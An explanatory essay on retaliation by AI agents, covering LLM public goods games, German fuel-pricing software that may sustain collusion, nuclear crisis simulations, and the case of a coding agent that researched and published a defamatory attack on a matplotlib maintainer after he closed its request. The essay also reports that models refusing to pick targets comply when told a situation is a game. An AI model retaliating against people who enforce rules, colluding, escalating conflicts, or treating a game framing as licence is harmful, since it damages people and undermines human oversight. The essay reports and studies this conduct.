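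The models that joined the group with sanctions most often tended to contribute more, but this doesn't show that sanctions raised contributions. The agents chose their own groups, and a model inclined to contribute may also be inclined to join. Llama's cooperation did not depend on heavy fines. It contributed 18.8 tokens on average when a fine removed only one token instead of three, and 18.5 when an agent had to spend three times as many tokens to impose a fine, though Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each of these variations only once.

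The models also preferred rewards to fines. In the human experiment that inspired the design, people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. The models punished between almost 0 and 0.88 times per reward.

Fines still lowered payoffs a lot. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so without any punishment the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 for each token of the average contribution. For o3-mini (high), that comes to 47.5, but its agents averaged 37.0. Punishment therefore destroyed about 10.6 tokens per agent in each round, more than the 7.5 that contributing had created. The agents would have earned more if none of them had contributed or punished. GPT-4o-mini lost about 7.5 of the 8.9 tokens it had gained from contributing. GPT-4o lost only about 0.2, which is why it earned more than Llama despite contributing less.

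Newer models may no longer show the divide between reasoning models and the rest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games, each played only once. The newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. The models had instructions to maximise their own points, though, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from models that had no stated goal.

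### Which agents the models punish

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft from June, tests punishment more cleanly because the agents had no rewards and no choice of group. Teo ran the standard public goods game on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an openly available family of models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Four agents stayed together for ten rounds, with the usual 20 tokens a round and return of 0.4 per token contributed. In the version with punishment, each agent could then assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

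| Model size | Last-round contribution, no punishment | Last-round contribution, punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed, all rounds | The same, round 1 only | Correlation of punishment received and then given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
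| 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

*A positive figure in the fourth and fifth columns means that high contributors drew more punishment. A negative one means that low contributors did.*

At every size, agents contributed less in the last round when they could punish. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Without punishment, people's contributions usually fall over time, whereas the models' stayed level or rose. Punishment therefore had less of a decline to prevent among the models, but that can't explain why it lowered their contributions.

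Three of the six models punished antisocially, targeting high contributors. If the figures in the table count punishment points, an agent running on the 1.5B model lost about 1.9 tokens in fines for each extra token it contributed, on top of the 0.6 tokens that contributing itself cost. The 32B model targeted low contributors. Its agents saved 0.6 tokens for each token they withheld but lost about 0.75 in fines, so contributing was the better choice on average. They still contributed slightly less than they did without punishment. The pattern shifted when Teo reworded the instructions, and Teo treats it as a finding that needs replication.

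People may punish high contributors out of revenge for earlier fines. The models show little sign of this. The correlations between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave out in the next are close to zero, ranging from −0.13 to +0.12.

In the first round, before any agent had been punished, the 1.5B and 14B models directed punishment at high contributors, so that punishment can't have been revenge. A developer who sees one AI agent punish a generous one therefore shouldn't assume that the two are feuding, or that erasing the punisher's memory would stop the punishment.

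The correlations are weaker evidence, because Teo's agents had little opportunity to take revenge. When an agent decided whom to punish, its prompt listed only the current round's contributions, not any punishment the agent had received earlier. The prompt also stated that targets would never learn who had punished them. The software recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read a model's answer, which could pull a real correlation towards zero. The 7B model targeted low contributors in round one and high contributors later, as a vengeful group might, but the agents that received more punishment then gave out slightly less.

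Teo's results give reason to doubt that models retaliate for the same reasons as people, or against the same targets. But several models retaliated almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma, where a model can see exactly what its partner did.

### Messages and inherited lessons

Cooperative agents also seem to have become targets in mixed groups. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four different models played ten rounds of a public goods game with punishment. When each agent could first send a one-word message, contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the maximum, but average payoffs fell by 31%. Madmoun and Lahlou report that signalling an intention to cooperate attracted exploitation and punishment.

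That result is surprising because, in the human experiments, communication was the best predictor that punishment would help. One word may not be enough for a group to agree on who deserves a fine.

Messages worked much better when the experimenters raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 4. All the agents then contributed everything, and payoffs rose slightly. But with four players and a multiplier of 4, an agent gets back a full token for each one it contributes, so this version doesn't test whether agents will contribute when free riding would earn them more.

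Madmoun and Lahlou also tested whether lessons from earlier games would help. Groups first played a series of shorter games, mostly ones in which players gain by defecting. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, summarised what had happened as advice, which the agents read before they played the game with punishment. Agents given this advice earned an average of 154 tokens, compared with 212 for groups that had played no earlier games. Groups that played the same series but received bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 251.

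Agents carried over the expectation that others would betray them in 62% of the reasoning samples from groups given the strategic lessons, compared with fewer than 5% of those from groups given bland advice. Distrust can therefore pass from one game to the next through a written summary, even when the new game gives agents better reasons to cooperate. How the lessons lowered payoffs is less clear, because the reported cooperation rate was zero with either kind of advice.

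### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues compared four alternatives to fines for deterring free riders, using mixed groups of six models and telling each model to maximise its own points. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0.

With **repetition**, the same agents keep playing together, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and can see the last three rounds. With **reputation**, agents change partners every round but can see each new partner's recent record. A fuller version of reputation also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.

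A **mediator** is a program that chooses an agent's move if the agent lets it. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both use it, but defects for a player who uses it alone. An agent whose partner uses the mediator then gets 2 points by also using it and at most 1 by not using it. The mediator retaliates in the same round as the offence, so the agents don't have to remember past offences.

A **contract** commits players to transfer points depending on their moves. If a defector must give 2 points to a partner who cooperated, a lone defector's score falls from 3 to 1 and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 2. Each player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The transfer deters defection as a fine would, but the other player receives the points instead of losing some of its own.

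The agents proposed mediators and contracts, voted on them, and then played under the winning proposal. Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational players could sustain cooperation with a mediator or a contract. They could also sustain it with repetition or the fuller kind of reputation, if the game is likely enough to continue. The proofs rely on threats similar to grim trigger. In practice, the models did far better with some arrangements than with others.

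| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Three-player public goods game | Average of all four games | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36% | 10% | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 80% | 100% |

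*Share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved. 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates.*

Repetition did nearly as well as a contract in the prisoner's dilemma but much worse with three players, as one would expect if an agent can retaliate against one free rider only by withholding its contribution from everyone. A contract can single out the free rider. Under 94% of the contracts proposed in the public goods game, no agent could earn more by contributing less than everything, whatever the others did.

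Reputation was the least successful arrangement. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Free riders may also have damaged other agents' reputations, since an agent that justifiably defects against a free rider can look like a defector to its next partner.

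The models in *CoopEval* cooperated less when they had the fuller records, even though these should let agents recognise that such a defection was justified. In the donation game, by contrast, Claude's groups cooperated less when donors could no longer see what earlier recipients had given. The Claude agents were all copies of one model and had inherited strategies that used the extra information, whereas the agents in *CoopEval* came from six different models and had to interpret it from scratch.

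The last column of the table shows what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models scored best. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, this leads to almost full cooperation, because models that fail to cooperate lose users. Without any of these arrangements, it removes the few cooperative models. These results are calculated from the six models' scores, and the models did not learn anything new.

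Contracts also have drawbacks. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if nobody had contributed. A small Qwen model averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 available from equal cooperation. Claude seems to have accepted contracts that gave the other players too many points, although its results varied a lot between repeats. Contracts must also be enforced. The experimenters' software transferred the points automatically, but an agent outside the experiment might refuse to pay. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that firms' agents could use contracts to collude.

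*CoopEval* did not include costly punishment, so we can't compare it with contracts on the same models. Across studies, contracts look better than punishment. Contracts recovered most of the possible gain in *CoopEval*'s public goods game, while punishment lowered contributions in all of Teo's groups and destroyed much of what some groups in *Corrupted by Reasoning* had gained. But the punishment studies used older models, different instructions and larger groups.

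### Habit or response?

Comparing identical groups with and without the option to punish, as Teo did, shows what that option changes. Explaining the agents' behavior is much harder, because a group of copies may cooperate out of habit.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this with five recent models in a game without punishment. Six players had ten rounds to bring a shared pool up to a target. If they failed, a catastrophe might destroy everything they had kept. Four of the five models contributed even when the chance of a catastrophe was zero, so contributing could only lose them money. When the researchers replaced the other players with programs that followed fixed rules, no model consistently found the most profitable response.

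A group that contributes generously when its members can punish each other might have contributed just as much without the threat of punishment, as Llama's steady contributions in *Corrupted by Reasoning* suggest. A better test would pair a model with a program that contributes only after someone has fined it. If the model uses punishment to change behaviour, it should learn to fine this program but not one that never responds to fines.

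Cooperation also depends on the models' instructions and on the rules for deciding which agents survive. Most of the models that contributed at zero risk contributed less once Huynh and colleagues told them that only their own payoff counted. When the researchers calculated which models would spread, selection in a population of six favoured the model that contributed least, because it always earned more than the others in its group. In a larger population with randomly mixed groups, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its share, provided the risk was moderate or high. Vallinder and Hughes chose survivors from populations of only 12, so their results might also differ in larger ones.

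Revenge against a particular punisher remains largely untested in groups of language models. Vallinder and Hughes's agents never met twice, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents new labels every round, and Teo's agents never learned who had fined them. When Fehl and colleagues let human players know who had punished whom and gave them several rounds to respond, groups of four averaged about one vendetta per game. Unless language models have the same information and the same chance to fine a punisher back, their restraint can't count as evidence that they don't feud.

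## Systems in use: fuel pricing software and a coding agent's attack on a maintainer

Agents outside the laboratory can often identify who acted against them. Pricing software at a German petrol station can detect a rival's price cut almost at once. In February 2026, an AI agent looked up the volunteer who had rejected its code and published an attack on him. The petrol station data cover thousands of sellers but don't show how their software sets prices. The coding agent's dispute is publicly documented in detail, but it is a single case.

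### Working out which stations used software

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government database, which feeds apps and car navigation systems. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap fuel, but it also prevents stations from undercutting their neighbours in secret. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses the database's prices from January 2016 to December 2018 to study what happened when pricing software became widely available in 2017.

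No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from three measures: how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the average change was, and how quickly it responded to a rival's change. For each measure, they tested every week as a possible turning point and chose the one that best divided the station's record into before and after. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its turning points fell within four weeks of each other.

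About 30% of stations (3,323) met this test, and more than half of them switched in the spring or summer of 2017. The average number of price changes rose from six to nine a day at stations with a turning point in that measure, and average reaction time fell from 64 minutes to 54 at stations with a turning point in reaction time. An article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarises a later version of the study, which replaced the size of price changes with two other markers, a station's responses to crude oil prices and to local weather, and classed about 20% of stations as adopters. Both tests must mislabel some stations, but it is unlikely that so many changed their habits at that time for some other reason.

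Stations that adopted the software tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, so comparing them directly with other stations would be misleading. Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would, and estimated the software's effect from that prediction. This works only if adoption at a brand's other stations affects a station's profits solely by making that station more likely to adopt. It would fail if, for example, brands that bought the software also decided to raise prices everywhere. In that case, stations with no local competitor should have become more profitable too, and on average they did not.

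### Higher margins, but only between two programs

The study measures profitability by the margin, which is the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price. Stations without the software had an average margin of about 8.3 cents a litre.

| Stations | Estimated change in margin, cents per litre |
|---|---|
| All adopters | +0.8 |
| Adopters with no competitor in their postcode | +0.3 (not significant) |
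| Adopters with competitors | +0.9 |
| Two-station postcodes, one station adopted | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Two-station postcodes, both adopted | +3.2 |
| Both adopted, first six months | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Both adopted, months 7–12 | +1.2 (borderline) |
| Both adopted, after a year | +3.9 |

*Figures from the 2021 version of the study. The last five rows are averages for the whole postcode.*

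Margins rose by about 38% where both stations adopted the software and did not rise where only one did. If the software had only improved demand forecasting or the tracking of wholesale prices, a station should have gained from it whether or not its rival had it too. The published version, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), reports the same pattern in postcodes with three stations, where margins increased only if all three adopted.

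The 38% is a rough figure. Only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes ever had two adopters, and the margin of error runs from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents. Average prices in these postcodes rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

### Is it retaliation?

Assad and colleagues also found that when both stations had adopted pricing software, the chance that one would answer the other's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. After a year the increase was 23 points. The stations did not become quicker to follow a price rise.

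Undercutting also seems to have disappeared. In postcodes without adopters, the station that was usually more expensive charged less than its neighbour on about 10% of days. When both stations adopted the software, that share fell by an estimated 13 percentage points. This is more than the 10% baseline, so the estimate is imprecise.

Fast responses alone could make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, and a station that cuts its price by 1 cent draws 50 litres an hour from the other. Until the rival responds, the undercutter earns €13.50 an hour instead of €10. Once the rival matches the cut, both earn €9 an hour. If the rival takes an hour to respond, the undercutter gains €3.50, and prices would have to stay low for three and a half hours to cancel that. If the rival takes five minutes, the gain is about 29 cents, which the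 lower prices cancel in less than 18 minutes.

The delay of about a year fits the idea that the programs had to learn this. Assad and colleagues considered two other explanations for the high margins, but neither matched what happened. If the programs had merely failed to learn to compete, margins should have been high from the start and then fallen. If the software's speed were enough to soften competition, as another economic model predicts, margins should have risen when only one competitor adopted it.

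Even so, nobody has shown that the stations' software retaliates. The study records whether a station cut its price within five minutes, but not whether it went below the rival's new price or how long the cut lasted. In the laboratory, Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms responded to a small cut with a much larger one, which is hard to explain as anything but punishment. A station that only matches its rival's price may be retaliating or just trying to keep its customers. Clark and Ershov call the behaviour "somewhat analogous" to either punishment or price matching.

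Another difficulty is that the study uses reaction time as one of its markers of adoption, so the stations it counts as adopters will tend to react quickly by definition. This can't explain why they reacted faster to price cuts but not to price rises, or why the effect kept growing. The study also still found an increase in margins without this marker.

A simpler possibility is that both stations bought the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that many stations across Germany adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. A shared program could use information from both stations to keep prices high without any threat of retaliation between them. Assad and colleagues didn't know which software any station used, or whether its owner let the software set prices unsupervised. If owners kept some control, they, rather than the software, may have spent a year learning that price cuts are unprofitable.

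The speed of the change is puzzling, because Calvano and colleagues' algorithms would have needed much longer than a year to settle. The stations' software may have settled sooner because, according to its developers, it starts by training on past data. But it may also work in a completely different way, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that some learning algorithms can keep prices high without any threats.

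Forcing a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, would help to settle the matter. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities run such tests in simulation before firms use the software, and flag any program that punishes a rival's discount. At present, whether a program does this seldom matters in law. In most countries, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own and never communicates with its rivals breaks no competition law, even if the programs learn to collude. The American lawsuits that Clark and Ershov describe, against the rental software company RealPage and against hotel operators in Las Vegas, allege that competitors coordinated through shared software. Plaintiffs could win such a case without showing that the software punished anyone.

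### A closed request and a public attack

Punishment is much easier to recognise in the coding agent's case. Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteers maintain it and decide which proposed changes to accept. They had been receiving so much poor AI-generated code that they began to require that a human understand each proposed change.

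One of these volunteers, Scott Shambaugh, described what happened next in four blog posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). According to the first post, which the AI Incident Database reprints, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets language models act on the internet with little supervision.

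The change replaced one operation with a faster one, and the agent measured a 36% speedup. Shambaugh later said he had found the improvement himself and set it aside as an exercise for new programmers, although writing it up took longer than making the change would have. Coaching an AI agent through it would have defeated the purpose. The maintainers afterwards decided the speedup was too unreliable to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

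The agent searched through Shambaugh's past contributions and found that the project had accepted a similar change from him that improved speed by less. It then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, claimed that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact. It posted a link to the attack under the closed request.

The agent summarized these events in a further post, *Two Hours of War* (2026). It listed the attack under the heading "Counterattack" and gave four lessons, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The next steps it listed were to watch whether Shambaugh responded, perhaps appeal to the other maintainers, and document future incidents.

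The agent then apologised under the closed request and on its blog, and went on submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh knows of no further attacks. The agent clearly retaliated, but there is little sign of a grudge, although it had written down a plan that could have become one. OpenClaw agents start each session with no memory except their files, so a grudge would have lasted only if the agent had kept it in those files.

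The attack stayed online after the apology. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident, but had to withdraw it because it contained quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The agent used almost no resources to produce its attack in a couple of hours, and Shambaugh spent hours the same day writing a reply.

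### What the agent's operator said

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously about a week later. In a statement that Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, the operator describes the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had instructions to find and fix bugs, answer comments and blog often about its work. The operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, and when the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

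The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to act more professionally, but left it running for six days after the attack. The Decoder quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

The statement includes SOUL.md, the file that set the agent's personality. The file calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, support free speech and push back when people try to bully it. It includes the line "Don't stand down," but also tells the agent not to be an asshole. The file doesn't mention revenge or tell the agent to attack anyone, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was. It also invites the agent to rewrite it, so the agent may have added some of these lines itself.

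### Who or what decided to retaliate

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI or manually prompted a chatbot to write it.

Timing is part of the case that the agent acted on its own. According to activity records that Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, the agent worked day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in and apologised before the end. It also researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could have. These hours and this speed make the 5% scenario unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against human direction, because the operator could have sent an instruction at any point. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, thought the attack looked like something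 an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but noted that it would also be trivial to tell one to do it.

The agent's own comments don't help much. It later wrote that its operator hadn't told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident, which would fit the operator's account. But the agent also seems to confuse itself with its operator in that comment, and Shambaugh advised against relying on it much.

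If the agent acted alone, the personality file is an obvious possible cause. An agent that reads "Don't stand down" before every session might well treat a refusal as a fight. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote some provocative lines, the agent added others, and nobody paid much attention. The operator said that the agent spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it may have picked up some of its attitudes.

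The model itself may also have tended to retaliate, since several language models did so almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma. But defecting in a game is very different from researching a stranger and attacking his character. The published accounts also don't identify the model that wrote the attack. The operator switched between several models from different companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did.

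On the discussion site Hacker News, the commenter mike_hearn argued that the agent was copying people. Programmers have often written angry blog posts accusing maintainers of prejudice after a rejection, and language models learn from such writing. This is a plausible explanation of where a model could get the idea, and it is compatible with the other two. A model might have learned from thousands of online quarrels how an aggrieved programmer behaves, and begun to behave like one when the personality file gave it that role.

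Researchers could separate some of these causes by giving several models the same personality file and the same refusal many times, first with the file's combative lines and then without them. If the attacks stopped when the lines were removed, the file would be mostly responsible. If only one model attacked, with or without the lines, that model would be the likely cause. Shambaugh's 75% covers all of these possibilities, so it can't be used to distinguish between them.

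### Punishing the person who enforces the rule

Neither case involves punishing the kind of defector that makes retaliation attractive. A petrol station that lowers its price defects against its rival but benefits its customers.

Shambaugh hadn't cheated anyone either. The agent attacked him for applying his project's rules. The nearest parallel in the experiments with people is counter-punishment, which made players less willing to punish free riders. Shambaugh didn't give in, and the agent's code stayed out. But he had recognised at once that the author was an AI, and he had the time and knowledge to respond. A less prepared volunteer might start accepting doubtful code to avoid trouble, without anyone outside the project noticing.

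Shambaugh also had no good way to hit back. The operator was anonymous, and an agent can return under another name.

### How much a case report can bear

The matplotlib incident shows that a deployed agent can produce a researched, personal attack within hours of a refusal, with an ordinary personality file and no elaborate tricks to get around the model's safety training. This is true even if the operator ordered the attack. It is less certain that an agent has ever chosen to do such a thing unprompted, since Shambaugh estimates a one in four chance that a person was behind this attack.

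One incident also can't show how often agents retaliate. That would require knowing how many had their work refused and did not retaliate, and those cases are not reported. The fuel study can estimate an average effect because its data include 780 two-station postcodes where neither station adopted the software and 390 where only one did. It can't show what the software was doing to produce that effect.

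Better records would make it easier to learn what caused incidents like Shambaugh's. The operator's messages could show whether anyone ordered the attack, and a log of which model was running would narrow down the other possible causes. Shambaugh also asked for the history of the agent's personality file. About a week after the attack, the operator supplied one version but couldn't say when the line "Don't stand down" first appeared in it. The line may have provoked the quarrel, or the agent may have added it afterwards.

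## Escalation between AI systems: crisis simulations and safety arguments

The coding agent's attack on Shambaugh took up hours of one volunteer's time. A feud between AI systems that controlled weapons or power grids could badly damage both sides and harm people who had no part in it. Researchers can't safely stage such a feud, so they have put language models in charge of imaginary countries.

### Eight nations led by language models

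Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an early simulation of this kind in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight copies of one model each led a nation for 14 simulated days. Each day, every agent wrote out its private reasoning, sent messages and chose up to three other actions from a list that ran from peaceful diplomacy to nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then described the consequences. The agents' instructions said that their actions would affect the real world and did not mention a simulation.

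The researchers scored each action but never showed the agents the scores. De-escalation scored −2, maintaining the status quo 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60, so it takes 30 acts of de-escalation to offset one nuclear strike.

| Model | Nuclear strikes per run, neutral start | Average score, neutral start | Average score, after an invasion | Average score, after a cyberattack |
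|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 0 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.4 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.2 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4-Base | 20.4 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

*Averages over ten runs. Scores are per nation per day. GPT-4-Base had no training in following instructions or avoiding harm.*

No model became significantly less aggressive over the two weeks, and GPT-3.5's average escalation score in the neutral scenario rose from 10 to 26. All five models kept building up their armed forces, although disarming would have improved political stability, among other things.

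Retaliation doesn't seem to have caused most of this. If it had, runs that began just after one nation invaded another should have been much more violent than runs with a neutral start, but their scores were only one or two points higher. After a cyberattack, three of the five models scored lower than in the neutral scenario. Only one nation in eight began as a victim, so the averages could hide some retaliation. In one example that Rivera and colleagues print, GPT-3.5 planned a full nuclear attack on a neighbour because the neighbour had acquired nuclear weapons. A rule against excessive retaliation would not have covered this, because GPT-3.5 was attacking over what the neighbour might do.

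### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, both sides lost forces in the fighting, and a large enough lead in territory won the game.

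The software also gave the models something like a grudge. Their memory of old moves faded, but betrayals in which an opponent had gone far beyond what it had announced stayed prominent no matter how long ago they happened. Payne did not report comparison games in which betrayals faded too, so the effect of this rule is unknown.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
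| Reached a threat of all-out strikes or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins and losses, no deadline | 6–0 | 1–3 | 0–4 |
| Wins and losses, with a deadline | 2–4 | 3–5 | 6–2 |

*Percentages are of each model's 14 appearances, which count both sides when it played a copy of itself. The last two rows leave out those games.*

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. The escalation ladder ranks a threat of all-out strikes above limited nuclear use, so that figure may include some games with threats but no actual nuclear use.

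Threats usually failed. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be a threat or an alert, the other de-escalated on its next move only 25% of the time, and only 18% of the time when the action reached tactical nuclear use. The few successes came when the side making the threat had already shown that it would follow through. To tell whether threats made matters worse, we would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated after milder moves.

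Eight of the options available to the models were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. Models de-escalated only by becoming less violent, and the mildest action any of them took was to return to its starting position, which accounted for about 7% of moves.

Payne also suggests that credible threats can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude that rated each other as highly credible reached the nuclear level by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as highly and played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. This comparison uses one game for each model, in different scenarios, so it can't establish the effect of credibility.

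Accidents made the games more violent. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The opponent saw only the resulting action. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and points out that they could only make an action more aggressive. Accidents also caused two of the three all-out wars, both of them GPT-5.2's.

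Those two games ended immediately, so nobody can tell whether the other side would have forgiven the strike. In other games, some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable, which gave it an opportunity.

### Are the models acting out a story?

Perhaps the models escalated because they learned from writing in which nuclear crises escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would use them. A model that learned from these texts might well threaten freely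 and never concede.

Payne replies that all three models received the same Cold War-style background but behaved very differently. Each model also played both countries and kept its own style in either role. If the models had been copying the Cold War, they should have avoided nuclear use, as the real leaders did.

This reply shows that the background did not dictate the outcome, but some of the reasoning looks a lot like acting. Gemini, which Payne nicknames "The Madman", described its style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase that appears in the profile Payne wrote for one of the two leaders. Claude, given the same part, also wrote about its reputation for being unpredictable.

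The rules of Payne's game may affect escalation more than its story does. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and the more aggressive move gained ground. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the game did not reward both players for cooperating.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a border crisis in which AI players described their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. When the players also set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Telling that side to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear strikes. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which difference from Payne's design was responsible.

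Results like these can also be unstable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which models changed their decisions when a crisis prompt was reworded or simply run again. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that such games are useful for stress-testing models but should not guide policy without a safety case that others can audit. One of Matlin's concerns is that a language model often decides the outcomes of the players' actions as well as the actions themselves. GPT-3.5 determined the outcomes in the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, and a dramatic account of one day's events could have provoked the next day's attacks.

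Even if the models were acting, they might not be safe. An agent connected to real equipment would do the same damage whether or not it believed the situation was fictional. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested would decide when the question was a move in an academic game. In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), models that had refused to pick out targets in drone and satellite images complied once the testers led them to believe it was a game. Anyone who wants a model to attack can therefore try telling it that the situation isn't real.

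The objection means that Payne's percentages can't serve as forecasts. A better test would give the same models a conflict with the same payoffs but no Cold War vocabulary, such as one between two firms that can sabotage each other's servers. If the models still never conceded, the Cold War story would be a less likely cause of their refusal.

### Why an agent might need to retaliate

The main argument for building agents that retaliate is that others will exploit agents that don't. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy 50 units of an agent's resources unless it hands over 20, and carrying out the threat would use up 5 units of the blackmailer's own. An agent that never retaliates does best to hand over the 20, and the blackmailer can repeat the threat the next day. If the agent is known to refuse and to inflict 30 units of damage in return, the blackmailer would lose 35 units by attacking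 and gain nothing, so a sensible blackmailer would look for another victim.

GPT-5.2's results in Payne's games seem to support this. Without a deadline, it usually announced restraint and then showed it, and it lost all four games against other models. Claude, one of its opponents, wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated de-escalation was undermining its threats. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six of eight games.

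However, the rules gave territory to the more aggressive side, so a restrained player would have lost territory even if its opponent ignored reputation. GPT-5.2's later victories also came partly from surprise, because its opponents expected it to hold back. These games are better evidence that obvious passivity invites attack than that a reputation for retaliation prevents it.

Macé and colleagues, who want to make AI systems less spiteful, accept part of this argument. They want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and they acknowledge that an AI that seems less spiteful may get worse offers from its rivals. They expect this effect to be small because the rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is, or may have committed to a course of action before they find out.

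### Threats between committed agents

If the blackmailer in the earlier example has also bound itself to follow through, it attacks, the agent retaliates, and the two lose 35 and at least 50 units. Commitment makes a threat believable, but it also forces the side that made it to act if the threat fails. Each side's commitment would have worked against an opponent that was free to back down.

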